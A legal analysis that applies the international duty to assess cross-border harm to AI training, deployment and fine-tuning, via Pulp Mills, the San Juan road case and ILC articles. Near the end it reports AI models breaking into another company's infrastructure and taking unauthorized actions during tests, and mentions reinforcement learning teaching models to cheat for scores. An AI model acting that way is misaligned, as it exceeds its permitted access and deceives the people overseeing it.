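# Which stage of AI development must be assessed under the duty to prevent cross-border harm: training, fine-tuning or deployment

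## The duty to assess and the steps by which an AI model is made

Under international law, every State must take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm to other States. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule. It is part of customary law, which comes from what States consistently do and accept as binding, so a State cannot escape it by staying out of a treaty. The required care includes an impact assessment, which is a study of the harm a planned activity is likely to do, made before anyone approves or begins it. States and courts developed this practice for factories, roads and dams. A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is made in a series of steps over months, sometimes in several companies and countries. No court has yet said whether the duty to assess applies to any of these steps.

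### From smelter fumes to pulp mills

UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the rule through a few old cases. The *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928 treated reasonable care towards other States as a duty that comes with a State's sovereignty over its territory. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, ruling on fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, held that no State may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another State. The International Court of Justice added in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a State must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts against other States' rights. UNIDIR draws two conditions from these cases: the State knew of or could anticipate the risk, and it had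 the power to do something about it.

The standard of care is due diligence, which requires reasonable efforts in proportion to the risk but not a guaranteed result. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, set out this standard in its 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter on due diligence and AI, takes several points from the Commission's commentary. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. A State must also keep up with scientific developments that may reveal a risk. The rule covers a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of moderate harm, which matters for AI because the gravest harms that people fear from it are unlikely but disastrous.

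The leading judgment on the duty to assess is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina had sued Uruguay over two mills that private companies planned on the river between the two countries. The Court held that an environmental impact assessment had become "a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. It reasoned that a State fails to exercise due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river without studying their effects. The assessment must come before the project and be followed by monitoring, and each State decides what the assessment must contain.

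Uruguay was bound by the duty even though it did not own the mills. Interpreting the two countries' river treaty, the Court held that due diligence includes vigilance over private operators, for instance by monitoring what they do. On this view, a State answers for its own carelessness in supervising a company. Private companies build most of the largest AI models, so the duty would apply to few of them if it did not include supervising private operators.

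The International Court of Justice found Uruguay in breach of its treaty obligations because it had authorized the mills without first informing the joint river commission and notifying Argentina, even though Argentina failed to prove that the working mill had polluted the river. A State can therefore breach a procedural duty without causing harm. Coco and Dias hold that a State breaches the no-harm rule itself only after harm has occurred, but they class the impact assessment among the duties that require a definite result. If they are right, a State can breach the duty to assess before any harm occurs, and whether it has done so depends on when the assessment was due.

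### Whether the duty reaches AI

The Court spoke of industrial activity, not software, in an environmental dispute over a river that two States share. According to an analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, all of the Court's judgments on the rule arose from disputes over cross-border environmental impacts. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court extended the duty beyond direct harm from one State to another, to the climate system as a whole, but the subject was still the environment. Mayer, in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, notes that this duty binds every State, whichever climate treaties it has joined, but finds its content less clear. Scholars argue for extending the duty to AI, but no court has decided the question.

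Coco and Dias apply the no-harm rule to AI directly. They wrote in 2021 for a handbook on warfare, and had facial recognition and autonomous weapons in mind more than today's general-purpose models. They admit that the Commission's 2001 articles cover only physical uses of territory that have physical effects abroad. But they argue that the rule goes back to disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, before the environment became a global concern. The Commission's rapporteur wrote in 1983 that the topic was never intended to be limited to ecology. Coco and Dias also cite cases where lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage or the cost of relocating people counted as harm.

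This history is stronger evidence that the rule extends beyond environmental harm than that it extends beyond physical harm. The rapporteur's remark referred to "physical uses of territory", and the instances of non-physical harm are few and scattered. But even a rule limited to physical harm may cover more of the worst AI risks than it seems to. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers or to make a pathogen, people abroad fall ill or die, and human health is on the Commission's own list of interests the rule protects. The activity at home is also physical, if only in the sense that a training run occupies a data centre. Disinformation and the theft of private data are much further from physical harm, although Coco and Dias would include both under the rule.

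A more difficult objection is that the no-harm rule could cover AI while the duty to make an impact assessment remained confined to environmental law. This possibility arises from a scheme that Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, suggests in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*. He treats the no-harm rule as a broad foundation and the prevention principle as its elaboration within environmental law. The impact assessment belongs to prevention, while due diligence is the standard for judging whether a State has complied. Oyarzábal does not discuss AI and offers the scheme only as one workable framing. He also warns that environmental practice may be distorted if the Commission carries it over into general international law carelessly.

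The best reply relies on *Pulp Mills*, where the International Court of Justice derived the need for an assessment partly from due diligence, a standard that many fields of law share. A State can hardly take reasonable care over a risk it has declined to examine. On that reasoning, the no-harm rule would require some form of prior study in any field where it applies, even if the detailed procedures of environmental law did not carry over. This seems the sounder reading, though it may support only a duty to study the risk before acting. Losing those procedures may make only a modest practical difference, since the Court left the content of an assessment to each State anyway.

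State practice on cyberspace supports the argument less. UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree about the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace, what conduct it requires, how much a State must know and how grave the harm must be. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that a State should not knowingly let anyone use computers in its territory to commit wrongful acts. The group explained in its 2021 report that a State has the necessary knowledge once it is aware of such an act or has been notified of it in good faith. The group did not require States to monitor everything that happens on their networks. Because the norm applies once a State learns of an attack under way, it is a poor model for a duty to assess a project in advance. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and may clarify some of these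 points, but its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, has so far delivered only an introductory report.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges States to regulate AI because of the chance, however uncertain, that it could lead to human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they maintain is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify putting off measures against irreversible harm. They apply the principle through the right to life, which both human rights treaties and customary law protect. That right forbids State agents to kill arbitrarily and obliges the State to protect life against threats from others, including private companies. Citing a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, they argue that the obligation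 extends to dangers that arise on a State's territory and harm people elsewhere.

The duty to prevent harm depends partly on how certain the danger is. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about protecting particular people from violence, the European Court of Human Rights looked for a "real and immediate" risk to life. A speculative AI catastrophe would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing authorities on broader threats. The UN Human Rights Committee refers to "reasonably foreseeable" threats and has considered a rise in sea level ten to fifteen years away, while the European Court has required States to guard against activities that are dangerous in themselves, such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. These authorities show that a threat need not be imminent, but they give weaker support on how likely it must be, because the ways a reservoir can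 kill people are well known. The rest of the argument depends on the precautionary principle, whose exact legal contours, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, remain in dispute.

Druzin and colleagues derive from this an ongoing duty to assess the risks of the activity and a legal framework for its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. This list covers nearly every stage of AI development without singling one out, and they expressly leave the form of regulation to others. Coco and Dias also recommend assessment from early conception to deployment, but they address this recommendation to States that themselves design, buy, sell or use AI. A State whose private companies do this work has to infer its own task from the more general duty to supervise them.

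Other recent writing supports the comparison with environmental risk but does not make it more precise. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, likens technological risk to ecological risk because both cross borders, accumulate and may be irreversible. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report in which the UN human rights office calls on States to apply human rights due diligence whenever they design, procure, sell, deploy or operate AI. That duty is based in human rights law, so it can exist whether or not the no-harm rule applies to AI.

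### How a model is made

The phrase "from conception to deployment" is fairly easy to apply to a pulp mill. A mill has a site and an opening day, and in Uruguay's case the environment ministry gave each mill an initial authorization on a known date. More people are involved in making an AI model, and those who decide on one step may not have decided on the next.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run, in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. The developer's management decides on it, often well in advance, because the run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. During this run the model picks up knowledge that could later help someone write malicious software or handle a pathogen, and nobody can predict exactly which abilities the finished model will have. The run produces a file of learned parameters, called weights, which a thief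 could copy.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. The same company decides how to do this training, though often through many smaller choices by its research staff. The training can teach a model to use what it knows to complete long tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It can also teach a model to cheat to get a good score.

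The developer's staff may use the model before any customer does. This internal deployment may require only a manager's permission. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company can reach valuable systems, its mistakes can spread through them, and people outside the company have little chance of noticing.

External deployment commonly begins with an interface through which customers send requests over the internet, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The company's leadership chooses the release date. People in any country the service reaches can then try to misuse the model, but the company can still watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model.

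A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control permanently, because copies stay in circulation and anyone who has one can run the model unobserved and remove its safeguards.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The original developer can do it, but once the weights are public, so can any downstream developer (a person or company that builds on someone else's model), without asking permission and possibly in another country. Fine-tuning can make a model better at translation, or it can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how errors and biases in a base model spread into the systems that others build on it.

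Three AI laws already attach duties to some of these steps. The EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, places extra duties on providers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. All three laws regulate companies and do not determine whether a State has met its duty to other States, though a State may use such a law to try to meet that duty.

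### One model, two companies, two States

Suppose Company A, in State A, trains a model and later publishes it, and Company B, in State B, alters it. People usually measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes.

| Act | Who decides | Computation used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Company A | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | Company A | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
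| Internal use | Company A | none |
| Sale of access, two months later | Company A | none |
| Publication of the weights | Company A | none |
| Fine-tuning | Company B | 10²² FLOP |

Company A's reinforcement learning used 40 percent as much computation as its pretraining. Company B's run used about 1/42,000 of Company A's total. Three of the six acts involve no training, but they determine who can use the model and whether anyone can still withdraw it.

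Tran imagines a similar case in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. Tran observes that the local firm's liability is relatively clear, while the foreign developer's remains unsettled. Liability concerns who pays after the harm occurs, but the duty to assess applies earlier, when State A may not know that Company B exists and State B may have had no part in any decision about the original model. Which of these acts requires State A or State B to have completed an assessment beforehand?

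## The decision that must wait for the assessment

An assessment made "before the project" could come before the permit is granted, before digging starts or before the plant starts operating. In the pulp mills dispute, these moments were up to several years apart. The International Court of Justice has ruled on the timing twice, once mainly under a river treaty and once under general law. The legal basis matters for AI because no treaty sets up a comparable procedure for training or releasing a model.

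### What Uruguay did too late

A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay governs works on the river they share. A State that plans works liable to affect the river must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to make a preliminary decision on whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other State. If the commission thinks it might, or cannot agree, the planning State must notify its neighbour and supply the technical data. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two States have another 180 days to negotiate.

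Both governments accepted that the mills were large enough to fall under this procedure, but they disagreed about when it began. Argentina thought a very early plan was enough to start it, because the commission only had to make a quick first judgment. Uruguay replied that the commission could not judge anything until all the technical data were available, and that notice could come even after Uruguay had granted an initial environmental authorization.

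The International Court of Justice rejected Uruguay's reading. It held that a State must inform the commission as soon as its plan is developed enough for a preliminary assessment of whether it risks significant harm. The State need not have the full impact assessment by then, since that often takes more time and money. At the latest, it must inform the commission once its own authority has received the project for initial authorization, and before that authority grants it. The State must send the neighbour the full assessment before deciding whether the plan is environmentally viable, so that the neighbour can help make sure the assessment is complete.

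The dates in the judgment show how far Uruguay departed from this order. ENCE and Botnia were the companies behind the two mills.

| Event | ENCE mill | Botnia mill |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits its assessment or application to Uruguay | 22 July 2002 | 31 March 2004 |
| River commission asks Uruguay for information | 17 October 2002 | 16 November 2004 |
| Uruguay grants the initial environmental authorization | 9 October 2003 | 14 February 2005 |
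| Uruguay sends the file to Argentina | 27 October and 7 November 2003 | August 2005 to January 2006 |
| Uruguay authorizes ground clearing | 28 November 2005 | 12 April 2005 |
| Mill begins operating | not built | 9 November 2007 |

Uruguay had impact studies before it authorized either mill, and ENCE had submitted its study more than fourteen months earlier. Uruguay's mistake was to authorize the mills before sharing the studies. It pointed out that the companies had told the commission about their plans, but the International Court of Justice held that this could not replace notice from the State. By analogy, an AI developer that publishes its own safety plans does not fulfil its State's duty to notify other governments.

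The Court also held that Uruguay could neither authorize nor build the mills while the treaty procedure was running. It treated preparatory work, including the foundations of the Botnia mill, as part of the construction, although Uruguay had argued that this work was harmless. The ban ended when the negotiations failed in early February 2006, after which Uruguay could build at its own risk.

Vinuesa (2010), whom Argentina had appointed to the bench, argued in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa* that the ban on building should have lasted until the Court gave judgment. He objected that the majority rewarded a State for negotiating in bad faith, since it could resume building once the talks collapsed. The majority answered that the treaty did not make the Court the final judge of whether a project should go ahead. Under that ruling, a neighbouring State is entitled to be heard but cannot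 block the project.

Most of this detail binds only Argentina and Uruguay, because the commission, the deadlines and the duty to send notice through the commission all come from their treaty. The International Court of Justice said much less about timing in general law, requiring a State to have the assessment made before the project's "implementation". That word leaves room for an assessment finished after the first permit. Uruguay authorized ground clearing for the Botnia mill about two months after the initial authorization, and for the ENCE mill more than two years after it, so an assessment finished in between would still come before implementation.

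There are signs that general law is stricter than this one word suggests. The Court remarked that the treaty procedure was consistent with international law, because good faith governs cooperation between States. Uruguay conceded that a State must not carry out a project while negotiating about it. But the Court did not set out a separate rule for States without a river treaty, and it did not have to apply the general duty alone until five years later.

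### The road along the San Juan

That case led to the International Court of Justice's *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015). During a dispute over territory near the mouth of the San Juan, a river that belongs to Nicaragua, Costa Rica had begun a road along its own bank. The road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 kilometres. About half of the riverside stretch was new, and about half lay within 100 metres of the bank. Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had not first assessed the soil that would wash into the water.

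This judgment is the better guide for AI because the International Court of Justice found the duty to assess in general international law, not in a treaty. The Court also explained that the principle applies generally to proposed activities that may have a significant adverse impact across a border, not only to industrial ones. However, the harm at issue was still environmental.

According to the Court, before a State starts an activity that could harm another State's environment, it must objectively evaluate all the relevant circumstances to determine whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is, it must carry out a full assessment before the work begins.

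Costa Rica's counsel said that officials had made a preliminary assessment when they decided to build the road, and had found no significant risk. The Court accepted that such an assessment is one way to meet the first stage, but Costa Rica produced no evidence of one. The judges therefore assessed for themselves whether the road posed a risk as of the end of 2010. They considered its length, its closeness to the river, the storms and earthquakes in the area, and the protected wetlands nearby, and concluded that it did.

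Costa Rica also argued that an emergency excused it from an assessment under its own law. The International Court of Justice replied that a State's domestic law may determine what an assessment contains, but not whether international law requires one. It also found that Costa Rica had not shown a real emergency. The road was going to take years to build, and the government issued its emergency decree only after work had started. The Court left open whether a genuine emergency could ever excuse a State. If a government argued that its developers had to start training at once to keep up with a foreign rival, it would face a similar difficulty, because companies plan frontier training runs well in advance.

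Finally, Costa Rica relied on studies from April 2012, November 2013 and January 2015. The Court held that these did not satisfy the duty to assess, because they measured damage from existing stretches of road and suggested repairs but did not evaluate the risk of future harm. The main study came about three years into construction, too late for its findings to shape the design. Costa Rica had therefore breached its duty, even though Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm and the road supplied at most 2 percent of the river's sediment. Costa Rica also still had to assess any further works that carried a significant risk.

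The Court was less strict about Nicaragua's dredging of the river, a case it decided in the same judgment. Nicaragua had studied the project in 2006 and found no significant effect on the flow of a Costa Rican river, and experts for both sides later agreed. The Court concluded that there had been no risk, so Nicaragua had not needed a cross-border assessment. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* (2015) criticized this reasoning as backward-looking and argued that a State must judge the risk when it plans the project, whether or not harm appears later. The objection is sound, even though Costa Rica had appointed Dugard and would have gained from this view. If later evidence could settle the matter, a State could let an AI company train a dangerous model without an assessment, wait to see whether anything went wrong, and then claim that there had been no risk to assess. The road ruling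 leaves less room for this, because there the Court asked what the risk was at the end of 2010.

### When the State's part is to give permission

Costa Rica's government planned and built the road itself, and it also owed the assessment. With private projects, the State's role is usually to give permission. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm covers this situation by requiring any decision on authorizing a risky activity to be based on an assessment of the cross-border harm the activity might cause. The word "implementation" leaves room for an assessment after the permit but before the work begins, whereas Article 7 requires it before the permit.

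According to the commentary, the company normally makes the assessment, and the State is then expected to name an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the State to notify the States likely to be affected and to delay its decision for up to six months while it awaits their response. The pulp mills judgment found similar requirements in the river treaty, but Article 8 is meant for all States.

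However, the articles are not a treaty. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), an account by the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject, records only that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. Article 7 has good support in the Court's judgments, but the six-month pause has much less because neither judgment treats it as a general rule.

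A more recent text, the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), covers both public and private projects. Under Article 5, where there are "plausible indications" that an activity may cause harm, states must ensure that someone assesses the risk "prior to undertaking or permitting such activities". The Institute is a private association of leading international lawyers, and its resolution is not binding. The resolution concerns only the natural environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, so it does not govern harm that an AI model does inside another country. It is still evidence that specialists now understand the duty to require an assessment before a state permits an activity, as well as before the activity begins.

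Taken together, these authorities support the following order:

1. Before a potentially harmful activity begins, the State makes a preliminary assessment and keeps evidence of it. A plan developed enough to show whether significant cross-border harm is possible is sufficient for this.
2. If there is such a risk, the State ensures that a full assessment is complete before the activity starts. Where the activity needs the State's permission, the assessment comes before the permission.
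3. If the full assessment confirms the risk, the State notifies the States likely to be affected, and consults them in good faith where that is necessary to settle on preventive measures. The Commission's articles add the pause of up to six months.
4. The State decides whether the activity may go ahead. It must take the other States' interests into account but does not need their consent.
5. Once the activity is under way, the State sees that its effects are monitored.

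The Court has stated the core of this sequence as general law, at least for environmental harm. The rule that the assessment must come before the permit, not just before the work, rests mainly on the Commission's articles and a treaty ruling. Whether a State may postpone part of the full assessment until a later permit is a separate question.

States are likely to repeat Uruguay's argument about missing data in disputes over AI, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Court's answer applies fairly well to the preliminary assessment. Before a training run starts, the developer knows the size of the run, roughly what data it will use, what earlier models could do and how the weights will be guarded. That is enough to consider whether serious harm abroad is possible, though not to predict everything the finished model will do.

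### If nobody authorizes the training run

In most States, a company can begin a training run of any size without asking the government. None of the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York makes training conditional on a licence. Unlicensed private training therefore differs from both cases. Private companies planned the pulp mills, but Uruguay authorized them. Costa Rica's road needed no authorization, but the State built it itself, and the International Court of Justice described the duty as resting on "the State pursuing the activity". A State that neither conducts nor licenses a training run could argue that it never took a decision that had to wait for an assessment.

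#### A duty to create the decision

One answer is that a State with no authorization decision must create one. Under Article 6 of the Commission's articles, a State "shall require its prior authorization" for any activity that carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. The United Nations commentary defines authorization as permission from government authorities and leaves its form to each State. It adds that the State must find out whether such activities are taking place on its territory and take an active part in regulating them.

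The commentary supports this with a dispute from the American Civil War. A private British shipyard had built the *Alabama*, which became a Confederate warship, and the United States sought compensation from Britain for failing to stop it. The arbitrators criticized Britain for arguing that its international duties went no further than the powers its own law gave it. They said Britain had overlooked a neutral State's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The commentary also cites the 1986 Sandoz accident, which polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged afterwards that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

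The road judgment supports the same conclusion. Costa Rica could not rely on an exemption in its own law as a defence, so a state should not be able to rely on the absence of any law.

These authorities do not go as far as Article 6. The arbitrators in the *Alabama* case were applying neutrality rules that the two governments had agreed by treaty, and the Sandoz case is one government's admission after an accident. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence over private operators requires appropriate rules, vigilance in enforcing them and administrative control. A State could meet those requirements without issuing licences, for example by requiring developers to submit an assessment before any run above a certain size and giving an agency power to stop the run.

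The sounder conclusion is that due diligence requires the State to have some legal means of obtaining an assessment in time and of acting on the result. A licence is the most obvious means but not the only one. A law that only requires developers to publish a report at release would not be enough for a training run that was itself risky, because the report would come too late to change the run.

Under Article 6, a State that introduces an authorization requirement must also apply it to activities already under way, but according to the United Nations commentary, the State may choose whether those activities stop or continue while the operator applies. A government could therefore introduce the requirement in the middle of a company's training run without ordering the company to pause the run.

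#### Knowing about the run and letting it happen

Another answer, which needs no new law, is that a State that knows about a risky run and does nothing has in effect permitted it. The wording of several texts allows this reading. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court used the phrase "allow knowingly". The preamble of the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) refers to the freedom to "carry on or permit activities", and the Institute of International Law used the similar phrase "undertaking or permitting".

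"Permit" can mean to grant a permit or merely not to prevent, and none of these texts makes clear which sense applies. Article 7 concerns a decision on authorization, which the commentary defines as the granting of permission, so it does not cover a government that stays silent. But the Court's general rule depends on when the activity begins, not on a permit, so it can apply to a run that the State merely tolerates.

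It is harder to say how much the State must know. As Pemmaraju recounts, a draft article of 1989 would have bound a State only if it "knew or had means of knowing" that the activity was taking place or about to take place. After the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from an American-controlled plant in India, developing countries feared having to answer for foreign companies whose risks they could neither see nor manage. A later draft presumed that the State had the knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy them either. The Commission left the condition out of the articles. The United Nations commentary nevertheless states that a State must know, or should have known, that the activity carries a risk of significant harm.

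The largest AI training runs are hard to hide from a government because few companies can afford them and they need so many chips and so much electricity. The government may still not know when a particular run starts or how big it is. But the commentary describes a continuing duty to identify risky activities, so a State that has never asked developers about their plans cannot easily claim it did not know.

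The comparison with *Corfu Channel* is weaker than it looks. That case concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships, whereas a training run does not in itself violate any State's rights. Knowing about the run is therefore not the same as knowing about a wrongful act. Toleration also has no specific date, so officials never reach a point at which they must stop, read an assessment and choose. The only fixed moment is the start of training, when the assessment should already be complete. This answer may explain why a State is responsible afterwards, but it gives the State no procedure to follow beforehand.

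#### Permits for buildings, power and chips

A large training run depends on some government decisions. Governments approve data centres and connections to the electricity grid, and some license exports of advanced chips. These decisions are made on specific dates, and officials can refuse. Since the Commission leaves the form of authorization to each State, one of these might seem to be the decision that must wait for the assessment.

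Data centre approvals are poorly suited to be the decision that must wait for the assessment. An official who approves a data centre considers matters such as noise, water and power, not whether a model trained there could help someone make a pathogen. Article 7 calls for an assessment of the activity that the State is authorizing, which here is the construction of a building. The approval may also come years before anyone has designed the training run. At that stage, assessors would have little to examine even for the preliminary assessment that the International Court of Justice described, and Uruguay's complaint about missing data would be justified.

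A data centre built for one developer's next model is closer to being part of that project than a centre that rents chips to hundreds of customers. In the pulp mills case, the Court declined to treat a port terminal some 100 kilometres from the Botnia mill as a facility "associated" with it, partly because other businesses used the terminal. It did consider the port beside the mill, which was for the mill's exclusive use. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Court was deciding what Argentina's claim covered, not what an assessment must cover.

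Chip exports raise a different problem. The duty to assess falls on the State of origin, which has jurisdiction or control over the activity, but the State that licenses the export is often not the State where the training takes place.

These permits are more useful as a source of knowledge. A government that has approved a very large power connection for an AI developer can hardly claim that it did not foresee large training runs. It could also attach a condition to the permit, such as barring runs above a given size until an agency has reviewed an assessment. The building permit would then give the State the legal means that due diligence requires, without a separate licensing law.

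The modest form of the duty to create a decision is therefore the strongest of the three answers. If a State has created no such decision, its toleration of the activity can support a claim against it, and existing permits help prove what it knew. These arguments all rest on analogy, and a court could still hold that a State has no duty to assess an activity it neither runs nor licenses.

### Company A's timetable

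Suppose State A has no law on training runs and approved Company A's data centre in 2023. In January 2026 the company's managers decide on the size of the run, the data and the security arrangements. Pretraining begins in April, reinforcement learning ends in August, and staff start to use the model in September. In November the company starts selling access and publishes a safety report.

By January the plan is detailed enough for a preliminary assessment. If that assessment would have revealed a risk of significant harm abroad from the training itself, State A needed a full assessment by April. State A cannot rely on the 2023 building approval, because nobody examined a model then or could have. Its best defence is that it neither conducted the run nor permitted it. Other States can reply that State A knew from the size of the data centre that such runs were likely, yet gave itself no means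 of requiring an assessment. On the modest view of due diligence, State A is in breach from April, even if the model never harms anyone.

The November report came too late for pretraining, much as Costa Rica's 2013 study came too late for the road. It may be early enough for the sale of access if the company finished it before the sale and a public authority reviewed it while the sale could still be stopped or changed.

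The size of a run also affects what a government can be expected to know. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, Company A's pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about 87 days. Company B's fine-tuning run in State B, at 10²² FLOP, would need 40 chips for about a week. Company B could rent those chips from an ordinary cloud provider, and no planning officer or grid operator in State B would have any reason to notice.

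## Pretraining as the assessed project

State A has to finish its assessment by April only if the start of pretraining counts as the start of the project. The argument that it does has four premises. Pretraining commits most of the resources that go into a model and closes off alternatives. Some harm can occur before any release. Once a model exists, it is hard to refuse permission to use it. Under the law, the assessment should take place while choices are still open. No court has ruled on this argument for AI, but an American court accepted much of it in 1973, in a dispute over a type of nuclear reactor not yet in commercial use.

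### The breeder reactor case

A breeder reactor converts a common form of uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it uses. By 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission had made one design, cooled by liquid sodium, its main civilian project. In 1971 President Nixon promised a working demonstration plant by 1980, and the Commission expected to spend over $2 billion of federal money on the programme. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must write an impact statement when it proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Commission accepted this duty for each test facility and demonstration plant. It saw no need yet for a statement on the whole programme, because it thought the effects of a future industry could not be predicted.

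The D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) rejected that position. The judges reasoned that developing a technology affects the environment much as a construction permit does, since nobody can build the plants without it. On timing, they saw a conflict. A statement written very early contains only guesses, but one written after the technology has proved itself comes too late to influence anything. They told agencies to weigh four factors:

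1. how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon;
2. how much meaningful information exists about its effects, and about alternatives and their effects;
3. how far the programme is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options;
4. how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology succeeds.

The court found that all four favoured writing the statement at once. The agency's own papers undermined its defence. It had estimated how much radioactive waste a commercial plant would produce and how many plants there would be up to the year 2000, and had used a long-range cost-benefit analysis to persuade Congress to fund the work. The court thought that if those forecasts were good enough for Congress, similar forecasts of environmental damage would be good enough for planning. A court could reason the same way about an AI developer that tells investors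 what its next model will do but tells regulators that this can't be predicted.

The harm would come from reactors that electricity companies were to build years later, but the court still counted it against the research programme. By analogy, an assessment of pretraining would have to cover what people might later do with the model, as well as what could go wrong in the data centre.

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court took away much of the test's authority. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted an impact statement on coal mining across the whole Northern Great Plains. The D.C. Circuit had applied nearly the same four factors to a regional plan that it believed officials were contemplating. The Supreme Court said that the statute "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". It held that an agency must have its statement ready when it makes a recommendation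 or report on a proposal, and that there was no regional proposal. *NEPA Off the Top* (1976), a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, concluded that the ruling had undercut efforts to expand the use of statements on whole programmes. But the Supreme Court agreed that the government's new national coal-leasing programme needed an impact statement, because it was a coherent plan.

*Kleppe* weakens the argument about pretraining less than it first seems to. A company's general ambition to build better models resembles the situation in the coal region, where officials had no plan that anyone could analyse. A particular training run looks much more like a proposal, because it has a size, a dataset, a place and a starting date. The four factors are still sensible to consider, even though they no longer determine when an assessment is required under American law.

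The reactor case has other limits. It interprets one country's statute, and the government was running and paying for the programme itself, so the case does not help with a State that neither conducts nor licenses a training run. A single run may also be too small to compare with a national reactor programme. The closer comparison would then be the first demonstration plant, for which the agency had conceded that a statement was necessary and had completed one earlier than usual.

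### What a run uses up

Pretraining accounts for about 71 percent of the computation that Company A uses for training. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the pretraining run takes about 208 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour costs $2, the run costs about $417 million.

Some decisions made in pretraining are also hard to reverse. A developer can leave dangerous texts out of the training data, but once the model has learned from them, the developer can only try to suppress the knowledge or train again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material far better than models given safeguards after pretraining, during up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training.

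The claim that pretraining takes most of the money can be disputed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only a minority of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. The balance between kinds of training can also shift. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that AI laws largely assume that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. A pretraining run also commits a company less than the foundations of a mill do, because the company can stop the run on any day and use the chips for something else.

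These objections defeat the premise as a claim about budgets, but not a narrower claim about choices. Whatever share of the money pretraining takes, a State that wants to influence the data, the size of the run or the protection of the weights has to do so before the run begins. Stopping halfway through saves half of the run's cost, but it does not clean the data that the model has already learned from. If reinforcement learning later adds dangerous abilities, that may justify another assessment, but the first would still serve a purpose.

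### Harm before any release

During pretraining, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model's weights. These copies can be stolen long before there is a product to sell, and a thief can run the model in another country without the developer's safeguards. Security measures added after pretraining cannot prevent thefts during it.

The other early danger is the model's own conduct inside the company, which has already done damage outside it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that several OpenAI models broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, one of its Claude models took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity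 test by a British government institute.

These incidents weaken the case for choosing pretraining as the stage to assess. Both companies said their reinforcement learning environments were a source of the problem. If they are right, the danger arose after pretraining, and an assessor who looked only at the pretraining plan might have found nothing wrong.

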